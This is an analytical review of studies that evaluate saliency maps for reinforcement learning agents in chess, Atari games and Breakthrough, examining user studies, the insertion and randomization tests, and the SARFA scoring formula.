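Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, to 40 players. The players' ratings ran from 1600 to 2000, which is closer to the level of a good club player than to that of the "experts" described on the study's web page, and well below that of the masters who marked the pieces. A player saw each puzzle either without a map or with one made by SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method, or Iyer and colleagues' method.

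| Map | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA's maps raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points and saved about ten seconds per puzzle. Players did worse with the other two kinds of map than with no map, probably because they looked for moves involving the shaded pieces, which wastes time when those pieces are irrelevant. Greydanus and colleagues' maps made players faster but less accurate, so a shorter time is a sign of a useful map only if accuracy doesn't fall.

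The paper gives no error estimates, but a rough one is easy to compute. Forty players and 15 puzzles make 600 answers, or about 150 for each condition if the split was even. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each based on n independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With accuracies of 0.57 without a map and 0.72 with SARFA's, and 150 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 0.054. The 95% interval for SARFA's gain over no map runs from about 5 to 26 percentage points. The true interval is probably wider, because the 600 answers aren't independent. Strong players get many puzzles right, and many players get hard puzzles wrong.

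### Two versions of the results

An earlier version of the same paper reports a smaller study, with 15 players and 10 puzzles.

| Map | Correct, first version | Correct, final version | Time, first version | Time, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 56.67% | 77.53 s | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 72.41% | 52.95 s | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 37.48% | 40.84% | 60.23 s | 70.95 s |
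| Iyer and colleagues | 59.51% | 24.60% | 59.75 s | 102.26 s |

The two versions have different samples but report the same accuracy without a map, the same accuracy with SARFA, and the same mean time without a map. Three matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the final version reused the first study's answers for the condition without a map, that would explain the top row but not SARFA's row, where the accuracy stayed the same while the mean time rose by 14 seconds. The web page by Puri and colleagues describes the 40-player study and doesn't explain the changes.

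Parts of the final text also fit the old figures better than the new ones. It still calls Iyer and colleagues' maps marginally better than no map. This was true when their accuracy was 59.51%, but it is false at 24.60%. The text also claims a time saving of 31%. In the first version, SARFA's saving over no map was

(77.53 − 52.95) / 77.53 ≈ 0.317,

which is close to the claim. In the final version it is only 13.6%.

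The first study's figure of 37.48% is also odd. The study had at most 150 answers in total, and no share of 150 or fewer answers rounds to that figure. The closest is 3/8, or 37.5%. The figure could be an average of several percentages, such as one for each puzzle, or a misprint. Either way, readers can't tell from the percentages alone how many answers were correct.

The same gain of 16 points is much less certain in the smaller study because it had only about 37 answers for each condition. The rough 95% interval runs from −6 to 37 points, so there may have been no gain.

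In both versions, players did best with SARFA's maps and did worse with Greydanus and colleagues' maps than with no map. The result for Iyer and colleagues' maps changes from slightly better than no map to by far the worst, so the study doesn't settle how the two older methods compare.

### The map as a hint

The maps in this study explain the correct move, so they also act as hints. Suppose White has 36 legal moves and the shaded pieces can make 12 of them. Guessing only among those 12 raises a player's chance of finding the correct move from 1 in 36 to 1 in 12, even if the player understands neither the position nor the engine.

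Stronger players get more from the same hint because they can work out why the highlighted pieces matter. Sukhorukov and colleagues found that successful puzzle-solvers tend to look at the critical areas of the board. This correlation may simply reflect that good players recognise those areas. But if looking there helps, a map that shades the right pieces would give weaker players part of the same benefit.

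A hint can help someone solve a puzzle without reflecting how the engine chose its move, so the study measures help with solving puzzles rather than understanding of the agent. That help is still a real use for a map, and the drop in accuracy with the older maps shows that shading the wrong pieces makes people worse at solving puzzles.

Two more conditions would show where SARFA's gain comes from. One group could see only the moving piece and its target square shaded, and another the pieces the experts marked. If players did as well with these as with SARFA's maps, the benefit would come from being given a hint. A further test could check whether players solve later puzzles better after the maps are removed, because a hint can help with one position without teaching anything about the next.

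Testing maps from an agent that makes mistakes would better separate people's ability to solve puzzles from their understanding of the agent. Suppose a weak engine finds the right move in 60 of 100 puzzles, and its maps are so clear that a player who sees one can always identify the engine's move. A player who always copied that move would solve 60 puzzles but could predict the engine's move in all 100. A strong player who solves 90 without maps would be right to use them only to predict the engine's moves.

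### Matching and predicting in Ms. Pac-Man

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people recruited from the University of Pittsburgh. In the simpler of two tasks, participants twice watched a five-second clip of play that ended just after a crucial movement. They then saw three frames of object maps, the middle one from the moment of the decision, and judged whether the maps came from that clip.

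Half of the 20 test trials paired a clip with its own maps. The other half used maps from a different clip, in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. This choice of clips kept people from relying on her location alone to answer.

Participants averaged 61.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the standard deviation between participants was 14.0 points. The standard error is 14/√40, or about 2.2 points, so the result is clearly above chance, but it is only about 12 correct answers out of 20. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People seem to need practice with such maps, so a study that shows them only a few may underestimate how much the maps help.

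Participants could score well on this task without using the shading, by comparing the positions of the ghosts and pills on the map with those in the clip. To test this, a control group could see maps of the same objects with the shades shuffled among them. If this group also scored about 61%, participants were probably matching positions rather than learning what mattered to the agent.

In the prediction task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before a crucial move, then saw three further frames, either as ordinary screenshots or as object maps. They predicted the direction of the agent's next move, circled the elements they thought had influenced it and explained their answer. Iyer and colleagues ran ten test trials and assigned half the participants to each kind of frame.

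In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pac-Man to go left and eat a cherry. In the group with object maps, 60% expected her to keep going down, towards pellets that appeared dark on the map. Viewers naturally assume the agent will go for the cherry, and the map led many people to drop that assumption.

However, the second group saw object maps instead of screenshots, so any difference in the groups' results could come from the shading or from how much of the ordinary picture they could see. Showing both groups the same screenshots, with shading added for only one, would isolate the shading's effect.

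Iyer and colleagues also recorded whether participants' explanations were consistent with the maps. Consistency shows that someone has read the map as intended, but a person can accurately describe a map that is misleading. Correct predictions are better evidence that someone understands the agent, because they can be checked against its actual next move.

### Describing an agent and predicting its choices

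Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation, reward bars. An ordinary Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't reveal which rewards the agent expects. Their agent learned a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones, and chose the action with the highest total:

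Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Q₆(s,a)

Suppose attacking a large fort has an expected reward of 80 points for damage to the enemy and an expected penalty of 50 for later damage to friends, while attacking a small fort has a reward of 40 and a penalty of 5. The totals are 30 and 35, so the agent attacks the small fort. The bars show that the large fort's extra reward is smaller than its extra penalty.

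The researchers built a simple strategy game for the study. The agent controls a tank and must attack one of the four objects around it, which may be enemies or friends. It gains points for destroying enemies and loses points for damaging friends. A large fort can yield more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank, so the agent has to weigh an immediate gain against surviving to attack again.

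The program made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time. It removed the tank, turned a friend into an enemy, changed an object's size, turned a city into a fort, or altered an object's health by 30%. The object's saliency was the resulting absolute change in a Q-value component. Like the Q-difference score, this measures the effect on one action without comparing it with the alternatives.

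The 124 participants were students at Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 had at least ten hours' experience with similar strategy games. Each participant saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or no explanation.

Each participant followed the agent through 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could help only by teaching participants something about the agent that they could use in later predictions. This is a much harder test than the chess puzzles.

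At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. A longer account of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), lists the four main ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends and prefers large, healthy targets. Each was worth 25%, with small adjustments for further insights and errors.

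Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone improved scores significantly compared with no explanation. Anderson and colleagues then pooled the groups to compare everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and did the same for saliency maps. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference was significant for reward bars (p = 0.012) but not for saliency maps (p = 0.086). If the maps had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that they help.

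The descriptions suggest that the two explanations helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. This mistaken expectation came from the training method, which let the agent explore risky actions while it learned. A saliency map of absolute changes could hardly reveal the mistake, because it doesn't show the sign or size of the expected penalty.

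The insight associated with saliency was that the agent behaves differently when it is about to die, for example by attacking wherever it can do the most damage. Fifteen people mentioned this, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants had seen the maps, so a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur about 15% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives 0.4% for the eight people who noticed the exaggerated penalties. The researchers picked these ideas from a list of 18 because the differences looked interesting, which further weakens the result for saliency.

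The groups that described the agent better didn't consistently predict its choices better. Accuracy varied greatly across the 14 decisions, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved as the decisions went on. In some situations, the people who saw both explanations made the least accurate predictions, although they described the agent's general behaviour best. Someone can know that an agent prefers large, healthy targets and still misjudge how it will weigh a large fort against its own remaining health.

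The amount of information may have contributed, because effort spent finding the relevant image leaves less for working out the agent's strategy. The program could compute 140 saliency images for one decision, with five for each combination of four actions and seven reward values (six components and their total). Anderson and colleagues measured mental workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, success and frustration. The group that saw both explanations reported a disproportionately high load.

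The instructions may also have encouraged a misunderstanding. The researchers told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to understand but misleading. If an object scored low only because another could serve the same purpose, like the two knights in chess, a participant who thought of the map as the agent's gaze would conclude that the agent hadn't seen the object.

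### Choosing between agents

Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students at Oregon State University which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The researchers had trained both agents to imitate an expert agent, with a row of hint pixels added at the top of each frame. To build a flaw into one agent, which they call overfit, they made its pixels encode the expert's most likely action, so it could simply copy that action. The control agent's pixels were random, so it had to learn from the game.

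Both agents played at or above a human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The students first watched videos of the two agents without saliency maps and answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of students.

| More robust strategy | Without maps | With maps |
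|---|---|---|
| Overfit agent | 15 | 8 |
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Without maps, the students leaned slightly towards the wrong agent. With maps, 18 of the 26 who picked an agent picked the right one. Random guessing would produce 18 or more correct picks about 4% of the time. Students who changed their minds generally wrote that they had seen the overfit agent attend mainly to "the green dots", which were the hint pixels.

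The students also chose what they thought was the main piece of visual information each agent used. For the overfit agent, 21 students chose the ball without maps, and 21 chose the hint pixels with maps. For the control agent, the number who chose the ball fell from 13 without maps to 10 with them. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the maps made it harder to choose a single answer because they showed that this agent also follows the paddle and the bricks.

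The answers given without maps indicate how noisy the survey is. The two videos looked nearly identical, yet 21 students chose the ball for one agent and only 13 for the other. The main result, a shift of seven students, is smaller than this difference. All the students also watched the plain videos first, so some may have improved simply because they watched the agents twice. Having a second group watch the plain videos twice would measure this effect.

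Still, this study has an advantage over the chess puzzles because the right answer depends on the agents themselves. The researchers knew which agent had access to the answers, and students couldn't find out just by watching the agents play. However, the flaw was unusually easy to see on a map because the hints lay at the top of the screen, away from the normal action, so a student only needed to notice shading in an odd place. If an agent instead relied too much on one group of bricks, its map might look sensible.

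### Strategy summaries with saliency maps

Which moments of play people see can matter as much as how those moments are explained. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined saliency maps with strategy summaries, which are collections of short clips from an agent's games. One kind of summary favoured important states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return, and the other sampled ordinary states. The researchers tested each kind with and without saliency maps, using Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards.

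The maps were made using selective layer-wise relevance propagation. The ordinary version starts with the network's output for the chosen action and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive relevances of 3, 2 and 1. In the convolutional layers, the selective version gives all of a unit's relevance to the largest contributor, so the same inputs receive 6, 0 and 0. Repeating this through several layers concentrates the relevance on a few pixels.

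The resulting map is sparse and easy to overlay on a video, but it can exaggerate small differences between contributions. If the contributions were 3.1 and 2.9 instead, one input would still receive all the relevance. The method also needs access to the network's internals. Because it starts from the chosen action's output alone, it doesn't distinguish features that favor that action from features that raise every Q-value.

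Participants who saw important states understood the agents significantly better than those who saw ordinary ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though some evidence suggested that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on. These findings are broadly consistent with the results for reward bars and saliency maps in the tank game. People may learn from a saliency map which objects matter to an agent, but they also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

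### Trust and the differences between tasks

Iyer and colleagues want people to calibrate their trust, which means trusting an agent as much as it deserves. An increase in average trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. Suppose people rate a good agent and a bad one at 60 out of 100 each. Attractive but uninformative maps might raise both ratings to 80, while informative maps might change them to 70 and 40. The uninformative maps would then raise average trust by 20 points and the informative maps would lower it by 5, but only the informative maps would help people tell the agents apart.

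The Breakout survey comes close to measuring the calibration of trust, since the students had to compare a sound agent with a flawed one. But a forced choice can't detect whether the maps made both agents seem more trustworthy, while separate ratings of each agent could. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment of this sort by Huang and colleagues, which used self-driving cars and no saliency maps. Seeing critical traffic situations helped participants place more trust in the agent that had trained for longer.

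An example shows how much the choice of task matters. Suppose a weak chess agent plays a losing rook move because it overvalues an attack on a pawn. One map accurately reflects the agent's reasoning by shading the rook and the pawn. Another shades the pieces involved in the correct move, regardless of how the agent chose its move.

| Task | Faithful map of the blunder | Map of the correct move |
|---|---|---|
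| Solve the puzzle | Misleads the player | Helps the player |
| Predict the agent's move | Helps | Misleads |
| Choose the better agent | Can reveal the weakness | Can hide the weakness |
| Decide how far to trust the agent | Can lower trust, correctly | Can raise trust, wrongly |

The SARFA study asked players to find the best move, using maps from an engine strong enough to find it too. A map that faithfully explained the engine's choice would therefore have helped players, but so would a map that highlighted the correct move without reflecting the engine's reasoning. Repeating the study with a weaker engine, and asking players to predict the engine's move as well as find the best one, would distinguish these two kinds of map.

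## Computational tests of fidelity to the agent

A program can test fidelity without human participants by altering the agent's network or hiding part of the screen, then checking whether the saliency map responds as a faithful map should. Huber and colleagues used such tests to compare five perturbation methods in 2022, and believe theirs was the first such comparison for agents trained by reinforcement learning. These tests are still rare. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes a lack of systematic, quantitative analyses in this field, and Saulières repeats Huber and colleagues' results when describing SARFA's performance.

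### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues trained separate deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Deep Q-networks generally play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly, so the comparison covers both strong and weak agents. They made saliency maps for 1,000 states of each game.

Three of the methods use scores described in earlier sections. Occlusion Sensitivity applies the Q-difference score to square patches, Greydanus and colleagues' method applies the policy-change score to blurred circles, and SARFA compares the chosen action with the alternatives. The fourth method, LIME, hides random combinations of superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Huber and colleagues ran LIME with three programs for dividing the image into superpixels.

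The fifth method, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), covers the screen with random masks and records the chosen action's Q-value each time. A pixel's score is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that leave it visible. If a pixel is visible under two of four masks, and the Q-values for those two are 4 and 2, it scores 3.

Each method has settings, such as the size and colour of its patches. Researchers often adjust these by eye until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausibility over fidelity. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten varied states and scored them with the insertion test described below. For each method, they kept the highest-scoring combination that took no more than about three seconds per map.

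The time limit excluded some of the best settings. In tuning, SARFA did much better with black circles one pixel in radius than with circles two pixels in radius, but the smaller circles took 12 seconds per map. There were also only 20 candidate settings for SARFA and 10 for Greydanus and colleagues' method, compared with thousands for RISE and LIME combined. The tuning therefore probably didn't favour SARFA.

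### Replacing the learned weights

A trained agent differs from an untrained one only in its network's weights, so a faithful map should change when those weights are replaced with random numbers. The parameter-randomization check tests this by randomizing the weights one layer at a time.

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map for the same state.
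3. Randomize the layer before it as well, make another map, and continue back to the first layer.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Huber and colleagues used three measures of similarity between saliency maps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels' scores. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, here seven pixels wide. The third measure correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients, which count the directions of the edges in small cells of each map.

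They adjusted the measures so that pairs of random maps had an average similarity below 0.04. They compared the original map with each new map and with a copy of the new map in which every score had the opposite sign, then kept the higher similarity. Without this step, a map could seem to depend on the weights only because its signs had flipped.

Most of the methods passed, including SARFA. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, probably because LIME draws the same superpixels whatever the weights are, but they did change by the other two measures.

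Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. To find out why, Huber and colleagues first replaced the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They then replaced the policy-change score with one that uses only the chosen action's Q-value, and the maps depended much more on the output layer. They describe this as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism that the policy-change score takes every action into account.

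The formulas suggest a reason. In a simple deep Q-network, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before the output. Write d for the list of amounts by which those units fall when the program alters a patch, and w(a) for the weights of action a. The action's Q-value then falls by w(a) · d, so

Policy-change score = ½ Σ (w(a) · d)², summed over all actions

Q-difference score = w(â) · d, for the chosen action â.

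Suppose there are two units and two actions, with weights of (1, −1) for the chosen action and (1, 1) for the other. The table shows what happens if the two actions swap weights.

| Patch | Fall in the two units | Policy-change, before and after | Q-difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 32, 32 | 0, 8 |
| B | 2, 0 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The swap exchanges the two actions' Q-values but doesn't change the policy-change map, because the sum doesn't depend on which action has which weights. The Q-difference map does change, with patch A replacing patch B as the most salient.

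Random weights have a similar effect on average. With n actions and independent random weights of mean 0 and variance v, the expected policy-change score is ½nv times the sum of the squared entries of d. A patch that strongly disturbs the earlier layers will therefore tend to score highly both before and after randomization.

Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A program that shaded pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would also pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to find methods that fail altogether, and the insertion test to compare the rest.

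### The insertion test

The insertion test starts with a hidden screen and uncovers the pixels in the order of their saliency.

1. Replace every pixel with black, or with random shades of grey.
2. Restore the 84 most salient of the 7,056 pixels.
3. Query the agent and record its output for the action the map explains.
4. Restore the next 84 pixels and query again, until the whole screen is visible.
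5. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the most important pixels first, the output should rise early and the area should be large. Huber and colleagues chose this test over deletion, which hides the most salient pixels first, because they thought deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* uses deletion on a deep Q-network that plays Breakout and measures how quickly performance falls.

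Huber and colleagues ran the test with two outputs. They used the chosen action's Q-value to test how well a map explains the agent's estimate of the state, and that Q-value minus the average over all actions to test how well a map explains the choice of action. Wang and colleagues use the second quantity in their network. Huber and colleagues call it the advantage, although it isn't the standard Q(s,a) minus V(s).

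Q-values were near 1 in some Pac-Man states and near 50 in others, so each Q-value was divided by the Q-value for the complete screen. The advantage was not divided, because dividing it made the results vary more between states. The sizes of the advantage results therefore can't be compared between games.

The Q-value results show a weakness in the test, because a large area can mean that the output rose above its value for the complete screen, not that it recovered quickly. After the division, every curve ends at 1, but the mean area for Occlusion Sensitivity on Frostbite is 5.65 when the hidden pixels are black. If the area is the average height of the curve, as the other figures suggest, the agent gave partly hidden screens, on average, more than five times the value of the complete screen.

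A test that uncovers objects from most to least salient and averages the chosen action's Q-value favors maps that distinguish good objects from bad ones. Suppose the action has a Q-value of 3 on a blank screen, a pill adds 2 and a ghost subtracts 3, so the complete screen gives 2. If the map ranks objects by the size of their effect and ignores its sign, the ghost is uncovered first and the Q-value goes from 3 to 0 to 2. If the map ranks objects by how much they raise the Q-value, the pill is uncovered first and the Q-value goes from 3 to 5 to 2. Divided by the complete screen's Q-value of 2, the averages are 0.83 and 1.67. The map that ignores the sign scores half as much, even though it correctly ranks the ghost's effect as larger.

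The policy-change score's poor performance on this test may therefore be partly due to squaring, which discards the sign that the Q-difference score and SARFA's Δp keep.

### SARFA's results

With black pixels and the advantage as the output, SARFA had the largest mean area in three of the four games. The LIME column gives the best of the three LIME versions. The figures are the same in the journal article and the earlier preprint by Huber and colleagues.

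| Game | SARFA | Occlusion | LIME | RISE | Greydanus and colleagues | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The leads are too large to be chance variation between states. On Pac-Man, SARFA leads occlusion by 0.47, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.06 if the 1,000 states were independent. Consecutive states of a game are similar, so the true standard error is larger, but probably not large enough for chance to explain the lead. Having only one agent per game creates more uncertainty, because another network trained on the same game might rank the methods differently.

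Breakout is an exception on most of the measures, with LIME usually performing best. This may be because SARFA perturbs the large brick wall one small circle at a time. A two-pixel hole in the wall may hardly affect the agent, whereas LIME can remove whole sections in many combinations. Breakout also had the most variable results.

When the output was the Q-value, the order reversed, and occlusion had a larger area than SARFA in all four games, including Pac-Man (3.08 to 0.83) and Frostbite (5.65 to 1.53). Both methods covered small patches in black, so the reversal comes mainly from their scoring rules. This is good evidence that the scoring rule determines whether a map reflects the agent's estimate of the state or its preference for an action.

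### The colour of the hidden pixels

SARFA lost its lead when the test hid pixels with random shades of grey instead of black, and its mean area fell below that of a random map in all four games. Huber and colleagues suspected that the black circles were responsible, and repeated the test with SARFA maps made by blurring and occlusion maps made with grey patches. The table gives the results for the advantage when pixels are hidden with random shades of grey.

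| Game | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Occlusion, grey | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | −0.74 | 1.12 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Breakout | −0.92 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.76 |

Blurring moved SARFA above the random map in every game. The improvement is clear on Pac-Man and Frostbite. On Space Invaders, SARFA beats the random map by 0.13. The standard error of that difference is about 0.18 if the two sets of results are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

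Black patches probably fail here because they leave the black background unchanged, so empty areas score 0. But when the test starts from random greys, the empty areas are full of false detail, and restoring them may help the agent as much as uncovering a ghost. A map made with black patches doesn't show which empty areas to restore first. This doesn't fully explain why blurring works better, since a blur also leaves the middle of an empty area unchanged.

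The reverse problem appeared when the test used black pixels. Huber and colleagues say the blurred SARFA maps and the grey occlusion maps fell to roughly the level of random maps. This understates SARFA's advantage results, which were 0.23, 0.30, 0.44 and 0.21 in the order of the table, about two to four times those of a random map.

The blurred maps also allow a fairer comparison with Greydanus and colleagues' method, which blurs too. SARFA did better on the advantage in all four games, with both kinds of hidden pixels. The comparison is imperfect because SARFA's circles had a radius of two pixels and the other method's probably had three, and making SARFA's maps took about twice the original time limit. The result still suggests that SARFA's score contributes something beyond the choice of perturbation.

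The problem also occurs with image classifiers. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) chose replacement images intended to affect the classifier's output as little as possible. Even these images changed the saliency maps and the results of tests that used them.

In Pac-Man, covering an object in black resembles deleting it. Huber and colleagues say that SARFA with black circles therefore shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action. RISE came closest to working with every combination of output and hidden pixels, but it did considerably worse than SARFA or occlusion did when their settings matched the test.

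### Why SARFA does well on the advantage

Part of SARFA's success on the advantage follows from its formula. The average Q-value links the two outputs in the insertion test:

fall in Q(s,â) = fall in the average Q-value + fall in the advantage.

If hiding the in-game score lowers every Q-value by 3, the advantage doesn't change and SARFA gives the score no saliency. Occlusion gives it a saliency of 3, so the insertion test uncovers it early, which raises the Q-value but not the advantage.

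SARFA and the advantage therefore both ignore a shift common to all the Q-values. SARFA's better result confirms that its formula removes this shift in real networks, where a perturbation usually changes both the average Q-value and the differences between Q-values. The result is weaker evidence that SARFA's way of comparing actions is the best one, because any other score that removed the shift would have the same built-in benefit.

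The natural comparison for SARFA is with the fall in the advantage itself, which needs neither a softmax nor a relevance term. SARFA could also be compared with Δp alone. Huber and colleagues tried occlusion with a softmax during tuning, which amounts to Δp with square patches, but their article gives only a combined tuning score for Q-value and advantage. That score was lower than the one without the softmax. Separate advantage results for occlusion with a softmax would help show whether SARFA's relevance term adds anything.

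The advantage also doesn't directly measure what the agent would do. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 2 and nine alternatives each have a Q-value of 1. The average is 1.1, so the advantage is 0.9. If one alternative rises to 4, the agent switches to it, but the average rises only to 1.4, so the advantage of the original action is still positive, at 0.6. Recording how soon the chosen action ranks first, and whether it stays first, would test the explanation of the choice more directly.

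### Two formulas for relevance

The preprint and the journal article define SARFA's relevance term, K, differently. In the article, K is 1/(1 + D), where D is the KL divergence, as in Puri and colleagues' paper. In the preprint's appendix, K is D itself. This reverses the term's purpose, because K then increases as the alternatives change more relative to one another.

If K were equal to D, the white knight's score in the chess puzzle would fall from 0.73 to 0, because its D is 0. The black pawn would score 0.33 and rank first.

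The preprint and the article give identical results, so the code that produced them can't have followed both formulas. Either the preprint contains a misprint, or Huber and colleagues corrected the formula for the article without rerunning the experiment. Their published code should show which explanation is right.

If the code used K = D, the maps would barely have reflected whether a pixel supported the chosen action, because small perturbations usually change D much less than Δp. With D = 0.002, the score would be about 0.004 whether Δp was 0.05 or −0.05. The correct formula would give scores of about 0.10 and −0.11.

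The insertion test depends on uncovering the supporting pixels first, so maps made with K = D should have scored poorly. SARFA's strong results are therefore modest evidence that the code used the correct formula. If it didn't, the benchmark tested a different score, and its SARFA tests would need to be rerun. The finding that explaining a choice differs from explaining a state value would be less affected, because D is also unchanged when all the Q-values shift by the same amount.

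### Reconstructing the agent's action

Another test of saliency scores is whether they can predict the agent's move. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) computes the saliency of each object on the screen for every possible action, then counts the object as a vote for the action with the highest score. A pill to the left of Pac-Man, for example, should count as a vote for moving left.

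Distant objects rarely affect the next move, so Chen and colleagues tried two ways of counting the votes. The first counts only votes from objects within a certain distance. The second weights each vote by exp(−r²), where r is the object's distance, so a vote from an object one step away counts 0.37 and one from an object two steps away counts 0.02. The agreement score is the share of states in which the winning action matches the agent's.

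Chen and colleagues compared SARFA with occlusion and three gradient methods. They applied the softmax before computing the occlusion scores, so these are essentially Δp. Comparing them with SARFA's scores therefore comes close to isolating the effect of SARFA's relevance term, which isn't possible with Huber and colleagues' published results.

| Game | Δp, within a distance | SARFA, within a distance | Δp, weighted | SARFA, weighted |
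|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, simple grid | 66% | 52% | 68% | 65% |
| Pac-Man, screen images | 40% | 34% | 32% | 31% |
| Pac-Man, network with attention | 32% | 33% | 31% | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| Breakout | 46% | 34% | 33% | 23% |

SARFA did worse than Δp in eight of the ten comparisons and better by one percentage point in the other two. The relevance term seems to have made the scores less useful here for predicting the agent's action.

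Chen and colleagues found that SARFA and occlusion gave similar results on the grid version of Pac-Man while plenty of food remained. Near the end of a game, SARFA's maps began to link nearby food to the wrong directions. The researchers suspected that SARFA's K term had become dominant but couldn't explain why the amount of food mattered.

Negative values of Δp may explain this. Suppose the last pill is to the west, so moving west has a Q-value of 7 and the other three directions have 0. Without the pill, all four Q-values are 0. On the map for moving west, Δp is 0.75 and K is 1, so the pill's SARFA score is 0.86.

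On the map for moving north, removing the pill raises that action's share, and Δp is −0.249. West's share among the remaining actions falls from nearly 1 to ⅓, so D is 3.57 and K is 0.219. Puri and colleagues' formula then gives

2 × 0.219 × (−0.249) / (0.219 − 0.249) ≈ 3.6.

The pill therefore counts in favor of going north, and equally of going south or east, although it is the only reason to go west. When many pills remain, removing one changes the Q-values much less, so K stays close to 1 and the problem doesn't arise. Setting negative values of Δp to 0 would prevent it. If this is the cause, SARFA's weaker results on the grid come from the lack of a rule for negative Δp as well as from the relevance term.

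The agreement scores are generally low, especially for the games with screen images. One reason is that the Pac-Man results use only food and the Breakout results use only bricks. A vote among bricks leaves out the ball, which surely influences where the paddle goes next. A low score can therefore result from missing objects or a poor voting rule even if the saliency scores are accurate.

### Removing pieces in Breakthrough

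Pálsson tested saliency maps by removing pieces and letting the agent play on. These tests use only Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a pawn-like piece to the opposite side. His dissertation also uses Sudoku to study search, and chess to study the concepts that Stockfish has learned.

The agent resembles the Go and chess program AlphaZero. It learned from 630,000 games against itself on a five-by-six board, and its network outputs a policy and a state value. Pálsson compared seven methods for explaining the state value. SARFA wasn't among them, so the results are relevant to perturbation maps in general but not to explanations of a chosen move.

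One test took 10,000 positions and removed the piece that each map rated most important for the player to move. The agent then played both sides to the end. In positions that the network evaluated as even, the player to move won 51% of games when no piece was removed. The table shows the results in those positions for four of the methods.

| Method | Wins without the most salient piece | Wins without the least salient piece |
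|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley value sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Gradient times input | 49% | 52% |

Removing any piece can hurt a player, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. By this measure, the gradient method barely distinguished important pieces from unimportant ones. Shapley value sampling and LIME distinguished them best, although occlusion was best at finding a single piece whose loss hurt the player.

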